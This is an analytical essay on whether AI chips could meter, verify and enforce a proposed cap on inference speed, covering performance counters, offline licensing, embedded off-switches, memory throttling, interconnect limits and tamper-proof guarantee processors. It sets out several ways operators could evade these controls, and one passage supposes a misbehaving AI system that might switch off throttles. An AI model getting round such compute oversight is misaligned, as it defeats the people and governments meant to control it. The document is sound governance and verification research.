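# Can hardware verify a cap on AI inference speed?

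## What an inference speed cap would limit

AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100 are processors built for the arithmetic that neural networks need, mostly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Developers use them for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips run for weeks or months to set the numbers, called parameters, that make up a model. In inference, the finished model takes in a question or a task and produces output. This happens when a chatbot answers a question, and at each step an AI agent takes while it writes and tests software.

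Training and running a model are both essentially arithmetic. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Limits on training are normally set in FLOP because they concern the total computing used to make a model. A limit on how fast a model may run is set in FLOP/s.

An inference speed cap needs metering, verification and enforcement, which are easy to confuse. In a lorry, the speedometer meters speed, a sealed tachograph stores a record that police can check later, and a limiter enforces the cap by cutting the fuel above a set speed. An AI chip with only the equivalent of a speedometer might count its own operations perfectly and still give a rival government no reason to believe the count.

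### The proposal

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, proposed two hard limits on AI computation in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* (chapter *How to not build AGI*). Governments would cap the total computation behind any AI output, including training, at 10^27 FLOP, and the rate at which a system computes while it runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. He offers both numbers as starting values for governments to adjust. Developers would also have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s.

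The essay's *Appendixes* sketch how this might happen. The United States first asks companies to stop training runs that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, it requires chip makers to build in controls, so that any cluster with fast internal links and a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s needs regular permission from a remote "governor", who receives usage data and requests for more computing. An agreement with China and other chip-making countries follows, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the hardware then reports directly to that agency. Any model over either cap falls into the top risk tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until the parties agree to lift the cap.

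Aguirre lists five functions that chips could perform for the governor. One is a "speed limit", which stops a model from running faster than the governor allows. He gives only one sentence on how this would work, suggesting restrictions on which chips may connect or "more sophisticated means". The other four functions are proving the chips' location, connecting only to chips on an approved list (which other authors call a fixed set), running only for a licensed amount of use (an idea close to offline licensing), and producing signed proof of how a model was trained.

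Aguirre wants a rate cap to preserve human oversight. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, an earlier version of the essay, argued that people cannot stay meaningfully involved in a system that operates dramatically faster than they do. The later version illustrates this with a thought experiment about a chief executive who runs a large company well enough until everyone else in it starts working at a hundred times her speed. The earlier version left the limit open, but a footnote used a cut-off of 10^16 FLOP/s, which is 10,000 times lower than the 2025 cap. That figure was the top of Aguirre's range for matching the speed at which humans process text.

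Other plans focus on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22, but it sets no speed limit for inference. Scher and colleagues concede that once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference too, and they expect such controls to be more invasive. A cap on inference speed is one control governments could use in that situation.

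### Four quantities with one name

*Keep the Future Human* treats computing as something auditors can count with little ambiguity once good rules exist. Those rules matter a lot because "inference speed" can mean at least four things: the speed of one chip, in FLOP/s; the combined speed of a cluster; the computing behind one chain of outputs, wherever that computing took place; or the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a user sees per second in one conversation.

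A worked case shows how far apart these lie. Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, meaning those it uses for each token; many models hold more and use only some of them at a time. Each active parameter costs about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. At 100 tokens a second, which is quicker than anyone reads, one conversation needs

2 × 100 billion × 100 = 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

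The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would therefore allow about five million such conversations at once. It would not slow any of them. (The estimate leaves out the extra work of attending to earlier text, which grows with the length of the conversation.)

The cap would not prevent the chief executive's problem either. Aguirre estimates that humans think at around seven tokens a second. An AI worker a hundred times faster would generate 700 tokens a second, which takes 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s on the same model. The cap would allow about 700,000 such workers at once.

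Aguirre's own figures make running a model appear to require far more computation. He assumes the original GPT-4 needs 560 trillion operations per token, which gives about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s for text at human pace. At two operations per parameter, this would require 280 trillion active parameters, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives a reported total of about 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. The 560 trillion is probably a mistake for 560 billion. At 560 billion operations per token, human-pace text requires roughly 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap is 25 million times higher.

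A better case for the number comes from models that reason at length before they answer. Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, where a competent person needs 10 to 100 seconds. To keep up with that person, o3 would have had to run at about 10^20 FLOP/s, which is the cap. The cap could therefore constrain a system that does an enormous amount of hidden or parallel work behind each visible answer, while hardly affecting one that simply writes fast. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given result in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year, and says that a limit would not stay useful for very long if the most capable systems followed the same course.

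For any output, *Keep the Future Human* defines a "compute causal graph" containing every digital computation whose result could have changed that output. The graph includes the model's training, the preparation of its data and the work of any other AI whose output was used as input, and it stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input. The total computing in the graph is the Output Compute. The Inference Compute Rate is the computing used to produce the next output, divided by the time between the two outputs.

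For everyday use, Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate of one network running at a steady rate as about the total speed of the cluster it runs on. That holds if the whole cluster is working on one series of outputs, which commercial clusters mostly don't do. Suppose a cluster performing 10^20 FLOP/s serves the five million conversations above, all from unrelated customers. The operator is at the legal limit by the approximation, but each customer's outputs have a rate of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s by the definition, a five-millionth of the cap.

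If the same cluster instead runs five million copies of the same model as agents on a single project, reading and building on one another's drafts, almost every output soon depends on almost all of the work. The rate, as defined, then climbs towards 10^20. The chips do the same arithmetic at the same speed in both cases, so a counter of operations can't detect that the copies are now using one another's outputs.

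Aguirre counts a computation unless there is clear reason to think it independent, so the operator of the five million conversations would have to show that they are separate. The human cut-off makes the rule less strict, because the count restarts if a person substantially rewrites one group of agents' output before passing it to another group. The appendix gives no test of how much rewriting is enough.

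Counting FLOP/s also fails to distinguish many minds from one fast mind, which matters to the argument about oversight. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* recommends FLOP/s and FLOP per token as measures of machine cognition, and uses 10^15 FLOP/s as a rough figure for one human brain. By that estimate, the cap allows as much computation as 100,000 human brains. That could mean 100,000 minds at normal speed or one mind at 100,000 times normal speed, and the executive in the thought experiment would find these very different to manage.

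### How many chips the cap allows

Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, or about 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s. The cap is a hundred times larger, so it corresponds to about 100,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s.

These two equivalences use different kinds of FLOP. Chips can store each number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision but allows more operations per second, and inference tolerates the loss well. NVIDIA reports that its 4-bit format often comes within about one per cent of 8-bit accuracy. The H100 figure implies 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is its 16-bit speed, while the B200 figure implies 10^16. Lenovo Press, the computer maker's technical publisher, lists the B200 at 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 9 × 10^15 with 4-bit ones, so Aguirre's count fits the 4-bit speed, although he recommends 16-bit operations as the standard unit.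 The choice of precision matters even more for Rubin, the B200's successor, judging by NVIDIA's published specifications.

Chips needed to reach 10^20 FLOP/s at peak speed:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 50,000 | no 4-bit mode |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 | 11,000 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

At Rubin's headline speed of 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the count drops to 2,000. But that speed assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero, and the specified speed includes the skipped multiplications.

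Aguirre suggests that regulators set conversion factors between formats. The obvious rule, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, works for the B200, allowing 44,000 chips in every format. It fails for Rubin, whose designers favoured low precision, because it allows 25,000 chips at 16 bits but only about 11,400 at 8 or 4. The same problem arises at the lower threshold, above which the governor's permission is necessary. A rack of 72 Rubin chips reaches 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, well above that threshold, but 2.9 × 10^17 in 16-bit, well below it.

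By any of these counts, the largest AI sites exceed the cap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, converts each site's capacity into H100s. The Colossus 1 data centre reached 100,000 in September 2024, half a year before Aguirre published his number, and Meta's Prometheus site was at 760,000 in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out that a facility can run many workloads in parallel or divide its chips among several users, so these figures do not put Meta at seven times the limit on Aguirre's definition. But if regulators took the cluster approximation literally, they would have to break up or slow down sites that ordinarily answer millions of unrelated questions.

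### Peak speed and operations performed

All the chip counts above use peak speed, the most arithmetic a chip can do under ideal conditions. Chips often do far less during inference because of how language models produce text. In the first phase, prefill, the model processes the whole input at once. In the second, decode, it generates the output one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it.

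For every token in decode, the chip has to fetch the model's active parameters from memory. Patel and Singh describe the effect with a standard formula, the roofline model:

achievable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is the chip's peak speed, B is the number of bytes it can fetch from memory per second, and I is the number of operations it performs on each byte fetched. When a B200 runs a 100-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers for a single user, each byte holds one parameter and the chip performs two operations with it, so I is 2. The chip fetches 7.7 × 10^12 bytes per second, so it can perform at most about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 77 tokens a second. Its peak is 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so more than 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity is idle. If the same chip reads a 1,000-token prompt, it uses each parameter for all 1,000 tokens, so I rises to 2,000 and the peak speed becomes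 the limit.

Measurements match the formula on the direction of the gap, but not always on its size. *FlexLLM* (2026) reports that a small Llama model on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip, used the chip's arithmetic units heavily in prefill and much less in decode. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times more data per operation in decode than in prefill. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) finds that decode takes most of the time when inputs are short, and prefill does beyond a certain input length. In the tests in *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026), inference was almost entirely decode for reasoning models, the kind for which Aguirre's cap makes most sense.

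Operators narrow the gap by serving many users together, so that each fetch of the parameters serves all of them. In the B200 example, about 290 simultaneous conversations would bring the arithmetic units up to full speed if the chip had to fetch only the parameters. For each new token, however, the chip must also read that conversation's key-value cache, a store of intermediate results. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 43 gigabytes per conversation at a length of 128,000 tokens. A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory in total.

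A regulator would therefore have to choose between capping the chips' peak speed and capping the operations they actually perform. Peak speed is simple to check, since it takes only a list of chips and their specifications, but it counts arithmetic that never happens. A cap on operations performed is closer to Aguirre's definition. In the extreme case of one user per chip, it would let an operator keep about 300 times as many B200s as a cap on peak speed would, and all of them could run at full speed as soon as the work shifted from writing text to reading it, or to training. Slowing a chip's arithmetic (throttling) also doesn't necessarily slow its output. A B200 with a single user could lose nine tenths of its peak speed and still write 77 tokens a second.

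## Metering and slowing a single chip

### Chips built slow

The simplest way to cap a chip's speed is to build a slow chip. Export controls already encourage this. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales to China of AI chips above certain performance thresholds, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Manufacturers can keep selling there by designing chips that stay below the thresholds. One example is NVIDIA's H20, which the RAND commentary *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) calls "China-specific".

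A chip that lacks the circuits to go faster needs no metering or licences. Its owner can't speed it up with new software, and an inspector can check the limit by testing a few samples. However, the limit lasts for the chip's life. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that static limits leave a chip unable to run frontier AI even when people want it to. That seems too strong, because an owner can connect many slow chips, and Ansari points out that the export rules themselves provide no way to prevent this.

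During decode, a chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, so a threshold meant to slow text generation would have to cover memory bandwidth as well.

### Counters already on the chip

A regulator who would rather meter a fast chip could start with chips NVIDIA already sells. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND published a study of governance features for AI chips. According to Ansari, they found that NVIDIA's H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links to other chips. With some extra logic, a licence could cap these counts.

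Engineers use the counters to find out why a program runs slowly, so the software that reads them mostly reports how busy each part of the chip is. NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tool, for example, reports the fraction of clock cycles in which the tensor cores (the matrix-multiplication units) are active, which the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* calls critical for AI work. An inspector would need to know the number format to convert that fraction into FLOP/s. On an H100, a reading of 50 per cent corresponds to roughly 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 10^15 in 8-bit.

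The readings are averages over an interval. Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, report that one NVIDIA interface needs at least 100 milliseconds between samples and does not provide the raw counts. Its averages still include short bursts because the counters keep running between samples, so it would be adequate for a cap averaged over a second or more. Gaps in collection are a bigger problem. NVIDIA advises operators of its data-centre tool to pause collection before a developer profiles a program, since both may need the same counters. An inspector could not tell from the gap alone whether the operator had paused collection for profiling or to hide something.

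The counters are weak evidence mainly because the operator controls them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that users can reset them directly. The H100 has a more secure option, confidential computing, in which the chip encrypts data entering and leaving it and signs a report on its own firmware and settings (attestation). But Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, explains that NVIDIA switches the performance counters off in the fully protected mode, because a spy could use them to infer what a customer's program is doing. The counters work in a separate developer mode, which leaves open the data paths that debugging tools need. An operator of today's H100 therefore has to choose between fully protecting customers' data and keeping the counters running.

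O'Gara and colleagues say a secure meter would instead have to prevent users from altering it, reset only on permitted occasions, such as a licence renewal, and keep its total through a power cut. Flash memory keeps data without power, but it is slow to write and wears out, so it can't record every operation. They suggest saving the total about once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough energy to save the latest value if the power fails. Ansari considers adapted debugging counters the cheapest form of on-chip metering and the weakest against a determined opponent, and would reserve them for domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

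### Offline licensing

Kulp and colleagues also proposed offline licensing, in which a chip needs a signed licence to keep running at full speed. O'Gara and colleagues, who include Kulp, describe a licence that grants an amount of use, a meter that counts the use, and a mechanism that throttles the chip when the granted amount runs out. The meter could count time, energy, arithmetic operations or bytes moved to and from memory, among other things.

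The choice of what to meter matters more for inference than for training. A meter on arithmetic would record little activity on a B200 generating text for one user, and a meter on memory traffic would undercount the same chip's work when it was processing a long prompt. O'Gara and colleagues suggest tracking several quantities, partly because an attacker would then have to falsify all of them consistently.

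Ansari reports that in RAND's scheme, the chip falls to 1 per cent of its computational performance when the licence expires. The nearest commercial precedent is Intel On Demand, through which Intel sells customers licences to unlock functions already in their processors.

Even a fall to 1 per cent might not slow inference if it applied only to arithmetic. In the earlier example of a 100-billion-parameter model, a B200 with a single user performs about 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s. One per cent of its 8-bit peak is 4.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, three times as much, so the user would still get 77 tokens a second. The penalty would start to slow inference with a third user, because the chip could generate at most 225 tokens a second in total. To slow a single user, the chip would also have to restrict its memory.

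Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update to existing chips. It stops an unlicensed chip completely. The control loop has four steps:

1. When the chip starts up, or uses up its last allowance, it searches its memory for a licence. A valid licence names that particular chip, has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, grants a plausible amount of use and carries the regulator's signature.
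2. If the chip finds no valid licence, it sends a request for one and does no computing until one arrives.
3. If it finds one, it permanently records the licence number and adds the licensed amount to its allowance.
4. While the chip runs, it subtracts clock cycles from the allowance. At zero it halts and returns to the first step.

The clock is the regular pulse that keeps a chip's circuits in step. Petrie counts its cycles for four reasons. Cycles are the closest proxy for time in use, which is simple to regulate. Every AI chip can count them. Most chips probably have several clocks, so a mismatch between them could reveal tampering. Finally, the design only has to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure.

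The last reason does not carry over to an inference cap. At 1.5 GHz (1.5 billion cycles a second), an H100 can perform about 670,000 16-bit operations per cycle at its peak, but it may perform less than 1 per cent of that while writing text for one user. The meter subtracts one cycle in both cases. A licence in cycles therefore caps peak speed multiplied by running time, which includes operations the chip could have performed but didn't.

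### Off-switches spread across the chip

Petrie's firmware design depends on a few components, and an attacker who defeats one may unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore moves the licence check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, scattered among the chip's ordinary logic. Each block controls a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or steering data left or right. If a block stops working, the chip produces faulty results, so an attacker would have to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the logic around them.

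A block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to the authoriser. The authoriser returns a licence signed for that number alone, so an old licence doesn't work once the number changes. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring and then raises its allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation the block performs. The block stops when the allowance reaches zero.

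Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Each block needs roughly 9,000 logic gates to check a signature, which is just under 40,000 transistors at four per gate, and its remaining parts add little.

Unlike the firmware, these blocks count operations, so an idle block uses none of its allowance. But each block counts only its own operations, so a regulator who wanted to license a number of FLOP would have to know how many operations each block performs per FLOP. That ratio could differ between reading and writing text, or between number formats.

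### From a total to a speed

Petrie's two designs and RAND's scheme all limit a total. Such a limit restricts speed only if it applies to a fixed period, and then it restricts only the average speed over that period.

At 1.5 GHz, a chip runs about 1.3 × 10^14 cycles a day. If a regulator wants it to run at a tenth of its full speed and issues a daily licence for 1.3 × 10^13 cycles, the owner can still run it at full speed for 2.4 hours and then switch it off. With a million H100s on such licences, an operator would average 10^20 FLOP/s over the day, which is Aguirre's cap, but could run at ten times the cap for 2.4 hours. Because the cap is meant to allow human oversight, it needs to limit speed during those 2.4 hours, which a daily licence doesn't do.

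Shorter licences shorten the burst a chip can run at full speed. An hourly licence for a tenth of the cycles allows a burst of six minutes, and a one-second licence for the same share allows a tenth of a second. Aguirre's definition divides the computing behind an output by the time since the previous output, which is about 13 milliseconds for a model writing 77 tokens a second. A licence would have to be about that short to enforce the definition token by token.

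The regulator and the owner would pay for short licences in several ways:

- **Memory.** In the firmware design, the safest record of used licences is a row of microscopic fuses that the chip blows permanently. Petrie guesses that existing chips may have tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per licence, a hundred would last 100 days with daily licences and about four days with hourly ones. For one type of embedded block, he calculates that daily licences over five years need about 2,000 such bits; hourly licences would need about 44,000 in every block.
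- **Signatures.** Petrie's 2025 paper considers a million chips with a thousand blocks each. Hourly renewal would require 24 billion licences a day, or about 280,000 a second. One-second renewal would require a billion a second.
- **Reliability.** Petrie recommends licences that last for days, so that chips keep working while somebody repairs a broken connection to the authoriser. With hourly licences, an outage of little more than an hour would stop every chip.

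Besides allowing a smaller burst, short licences reduce what the owner loses when a chip powers off. In both of Petrie's designs, the chip then loses its remaining allowance.

The firmware design doesn't tie licences to calendar dates, so an owner could save ten of those daily licences and spend them one after another to run the chip at full speed for 24 hours. Petrie suggests that regulators demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock on the chip, so that each licence expires on a set date. The clock would need protection, since an owner might try to change its speed by altering its temperature or power supply.

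Letting the chip refill its own allowance would take fewer resources. A single licence could authorise, say, a tenth of full speed for a week, and a circuit on the chip could release the allowance in tiny portions every few microseconds. The licence could then last long enough to cover an outage without permitting a long burst. Neither of Petrie's designs includes such a circuit, but the Princeton study of throttling contains something close to it.

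### Throttling the memory system

Ma and Forzani, engineers at Princeton University, and two colleagues looked for circuits that could slow AI work on a chip while it runs. The user they had in mind was someone who suspects that an AI system is misbehaving and wants to slow it down without shutting off the whole machine, rather than a treaty inspector. They simulated an A100 cycle by cycle and tested it on the matrix multiplications that take up most of inference time.

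Their four chosen controls all restrict the chip's access to data. Three act on the L2 cache, a store on the chip that holds recently used data so that the cores don't have to fetch it from main memory again. One shrinks the cache by blocking new data from some of its slots, called ways. Another holds each request to the cache in a buffer for a set number of cycles. The third is a rate limiter, in which a counter issues one credit every few cycles and the cache must use up a credit to send a response. The fourth control acts on shared memory, a smaller store inside each core, and reduces how many of its sections can respond in the same cycle.

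The table gives the loss of speed when Ma and Forzani cut each resource to one eighth, or raised the delay eightfold.

| Control | Prefill (reading) | Decode (writing) |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer L2 ways | 80% | 3% |
| Slower L2 responses | 66% | 19% |
| Fewer shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% |
| Added L2 delay | 3% | 80% |

Speed here means one divided by running time, so an 80 per cent loss of speed means the job takes five times as long.

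The first and last rows have opposite results because prefill and decode use data differently. In prefill, the cores reuse the same data many times, so if the cache is too small to hold it, they have to keep fetching it from main memory. A longer memory delay hardly matters in prefill, because the cores have plenty of other calculations to do while they wait. Decode has little arithmetic to fill the wait, so the full delay adds to the running time. Shrinking the cache makes almost no difference to decode, because the cache holds so little reusable data.

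A cap on inference would need at least two of these controls to cover both phases. It would also have to work across batch sizes. When Ma and Forzani increased the number of tokens processed together from 128 to 4,096, the added delay lost its effect and the other three controls began to take effect, with the change occurring between 512 and 1,024 tokens. An operator subject only to the delay could avoid much of the slowdown by serving larger batches.

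Ma and Forzani also tried slowing the chip's clocks. Running the internal network's clock at one eighth of its normal frequency cut prefill speed by 87 per cent and decode speed by 59 per cent, while slowing the main-memory clock cut them by 60 and 68 per cent. They set these methods aside because slower clocks affect all kinds of programs, whereas their own controls did much less harm to most of the six non-AI workloads they tested. This objection is weaker for a chip that only runs inference, and a single control that works in both phases might suit a speed cap better.

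The circuits are small. Ma and Forzani count flip-flops, each of which stores one bit: 5,120 to mask the cache ways, 10,680 for the delay, 10,400 for the rate limiter and no extra flip-flops for the shared-memory control. Each control switches to a new level in one cycle, but the workload takes longer to slow down. In prefill, the shared-memory control and the rate limiter settled within about 5,000 to 7,000 cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000, because data already in the forbidden slots stays usable until other data replaces it. At the A100's 1,410 MHz that is about 57 microseconds, which is short compared with any licence period discussed above. The paper gives "50ms", about a thousand times too long, which seems to be a unit error.

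To estimate the effect on whole models, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated running times of the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. The totals followed the same pattern as the single multiplications, but attention, the part of decode in which the model looks back at the earlier text, was far less sensitive to the added delay. Attention took only a small share of the time in their tests, where the conversations averaged about 2,000 tokens and never exceeded 4,096. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the text, so the delay may work less well on a reasoning model with 100,000 tokens of context.

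Ma and Forzani expect the controls to work on newer chips because those chips still move their data through caches and shared memory. However, they did not simulate newer chips, and they accept that the ranking of the controls may change. Each setting slows a job relative to its normal speed, by an amount that depends on the job, so it does not correspond to a fixed number of FLOP/s. A regulator would therefore need to calibrate each type of chip for each type of work.

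The study assumes that nobody alters the chip and that a trusted authority, or a detector on the chip, decides when to throttle it. Ma and Forzani hide the controls from all software so that an AI system can't turn them off, but this also prevents an outsider from reading the setting. The design has no meter and produces no signed report. An inspector could time a standard program, but an owner who also held the key to the throttle could restore full speed after the inspector left.

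## Verifying the speed of a system of many chips

A system that reaches 10^20 FLOP/s contains thousands or tens of thousands of chips, so a meter on one chip reveals little about the whole system's speed. Somebody has to add up the readings from all the chips, and a rival government has to believe that the readings are accurate and that none is missing. A simpler approach is to limit how many chips can work closely together, which makes adding up the readings unnecessary.

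### Limits on the links between chips

Kulp and colleagues proposed such a limit, which they called a fixed set. As Ansari describes it, chips could exchange data at high speed only with pre-authorised chips in the same pod, and their connection to everything else would be much slower. Ansari also mentions a related idea from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, under which chips would have to send less than 1 GB/s (a billion bytes a second) outside their pod.

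Both ideas target training. When many pods train one model together, each usually holds a full copy and learns from different text. After every step the pods have to combine their gradients, the corrections to each parameter, or the copies drift apart. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained mostly on pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients fill 810 gigabytes, and each pod has to send and receive that amount every 6.2 seconds:

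810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s in each direction.

During inference, only tokens cross the pod's boundary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the same pod needs about 85 kilobytes a second when it reads text at full speed, roughly 1.5 million times less. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) write in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that "dozens or low hundreds" of chips have to communicate heavily to run one copy of a model. Copies serving different users don't depend on each other's results, so a slow link between pods hardly affects them.

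Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on four A100s in two servers. Traffic between the servers averaged about 10 KB/s for text inference, peaked at 700 KB/s for image generation, and ran at 2 to 3 GB/s for training. They also tried DiLoCo, a training method in which the servers combine their progress only once every 500 steps. It cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its bursts reached 150 to 200 MB/s and set off an alarm with a threshold of 1 MB/s. The monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and they call it "trivially spoofable".

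By these figures, a limit of 1 GB/s is too loose even to restrict training. Scher and Thiergart assume that better methods could cut training traffic 10,000-fold, to 13 MB/s per pod, and suggest a limit of 125 KB/s to make such a run about 100 times slower. If the 1 GB/s applies to each chip separately, a pod of 128 could send 128 GB/s, nearly enough for the ordinary training method. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that fixed sets may quickly lose their effect as training needs less communication. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 KB/s would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let operators switch a pod to full speed from time to time, perhaps once every 48 hours.

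For inference, the limit is looser still. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for a similar system, puts text at about four bytes a token, so

1 GB/s ÷ 4 bytes = 250 million tokens a second.

Lucid Computing calculates that a rack of 72 recent NVIDIA chips can read at most about 450,000 tokens a second and write about 100,000. The link could therefore carry over 500 times as much text as the rack can read. Even at 125 KB/s, it would carry about 31,000 tokens a second. A reasoning model may need much less than that, since its hidden reasoning never has to leave the pod. Aguirre estimates that o3 used at least 10^21 FLOP on each ARC-AGI puzzle, but a puzzle and its answer would fit in tens of kilobytes.

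A fixed set limits the speed of one tightly joined group. A pod of 128 H100s peaks at about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 1/800 of Aguirre's cap. Smaller pods would also exclude large models. Scher and Thiergart point out that eight H100s can't hold Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. But an operator with 8,000 pods of 128 would have ten times the capped speed, even though every pod complied with the link limit.

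The agents in those pods could also work together. The drafts they exchange are made of tokens, so a link with enough bandwidth for customers' questions could carry them too. Lucid Computing would make direct contact between pods harder by sending each request to a random pod. However, its design runs web searches and other tools outside the pods, in software that returns the results as new requests, and agents could exchange text through that software.

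### A second processor in a sealed box

To cap the total, an inspector needs a count from every chip and a record of which chips used one another's results. The most developed design for this is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. *Part II* of a three-part report for the British research agency ARIA (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how engineers might build it.

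A guarantee processor sits next to the AI chip, observes its work, applies the rules and signs certificates of compliance. It can check a rule locally, so the owner doesn't have to show an inspector the model or the data. It is also much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers can publish the full design. Outsiders could then scan randomly chosen units to check whether they match it.

A secure enclosure surrounds both processors. In one version, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and sensors detect the change in its electrical properties if somebody drills through it. The system could respond by erasing the secret keys that the guarantee processor signs with, or by destroying the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest destroying it with a surge of voltage from a capacitor, thousands of tiny one-way switches spread through the chip, or a reactive material that burns its surface. A battery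 keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The enclosure must also release up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, which is difficult because it has no openings.

The guarantee processor needs data that the owner can't falsify. Petrie and Aarne's preferred design puts a component called an interlock on the path through which data and instructions reach the chip. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved chips can read it. This can restrict chips to a fixed set with keys instead of slow cables. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's NVLink connections would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity.

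For a quick start, they would adapt the network card, which firms other than the chip maker could supply. That card handles traffic between servers but not the faster NVLink traffic inside them, so chips joined by NVLink would probably have to share an enclosure and count as one unit.

### Counting each operation once

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 operations and A would add them to its own 2,000, making 5,000. The true number is 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid the error by giving every chip its own entry in a shared log:

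1. The operator switches the chip off and on to clear its memory. The interlock creates a new session number with a count of zero.
2. As the chip works, the interlock raises the count for that session.
3. When the chip sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log.
4. The receiving interlock copies any entries it lacks. Where both logs have an entry for the same session, it keeps the higher count.

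A's log then has 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B. If a chip streams its output, the log is sent before the stream, so the interlock has to include in the log an allowance for operations still to come, and stop the stream if the chip exceeds that allowance.

The sum of a log covers all computing that could have influenced the data now on the chip, except anything that entered the system from outside. This is close to what Aguirre calls Output Compute. The local counts are the weaker part of the scheme, because Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can obtain them from performance counters, the chip's instructions or its power use. The problems of metering a single chip therefore remain.

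### From a total to a speed limit

Petrie and Aarne use this method to cap total computation, for example by halting a workload at 10^26 FLOP. They list accurate timekeeping among their requirements but do not describe a cap in FLOP/s. The table's middle column comes from their report, and the right-hand column is an extrapolation from it.

| Step | In Petrie and Aarne's design | Needed for a speed cap |
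|---|---|---|
| Count | The interlock counts its chip's operations | A separate count for each short period |
| Keep time | Each guarantee processor has a reliable clock | Clocks that agree across the cluster |
| Share | The log travels with the data | The log includes counts for each period |
| Check | The sum stays below a fixed total | The sum for each period, divided by its length, stays below the cap |
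| Respond | The chips halt | The chips slow down, or the interlock holds back data |
| Report | A signed certificate includes the log | The certificate also gives the highest speed |

The separate periods matter because results can arrive long after the work that produced them. If two pods each run at 10^17 FLOP/s for an hour and then exchange drafts, each pod's log grows by 3.6 × 10^20 operations at that moment. If the guarantee processor divided this by the second in which the draft arrived, it would calculate a speed more than three times the cap, although the two pods together never exceeded 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

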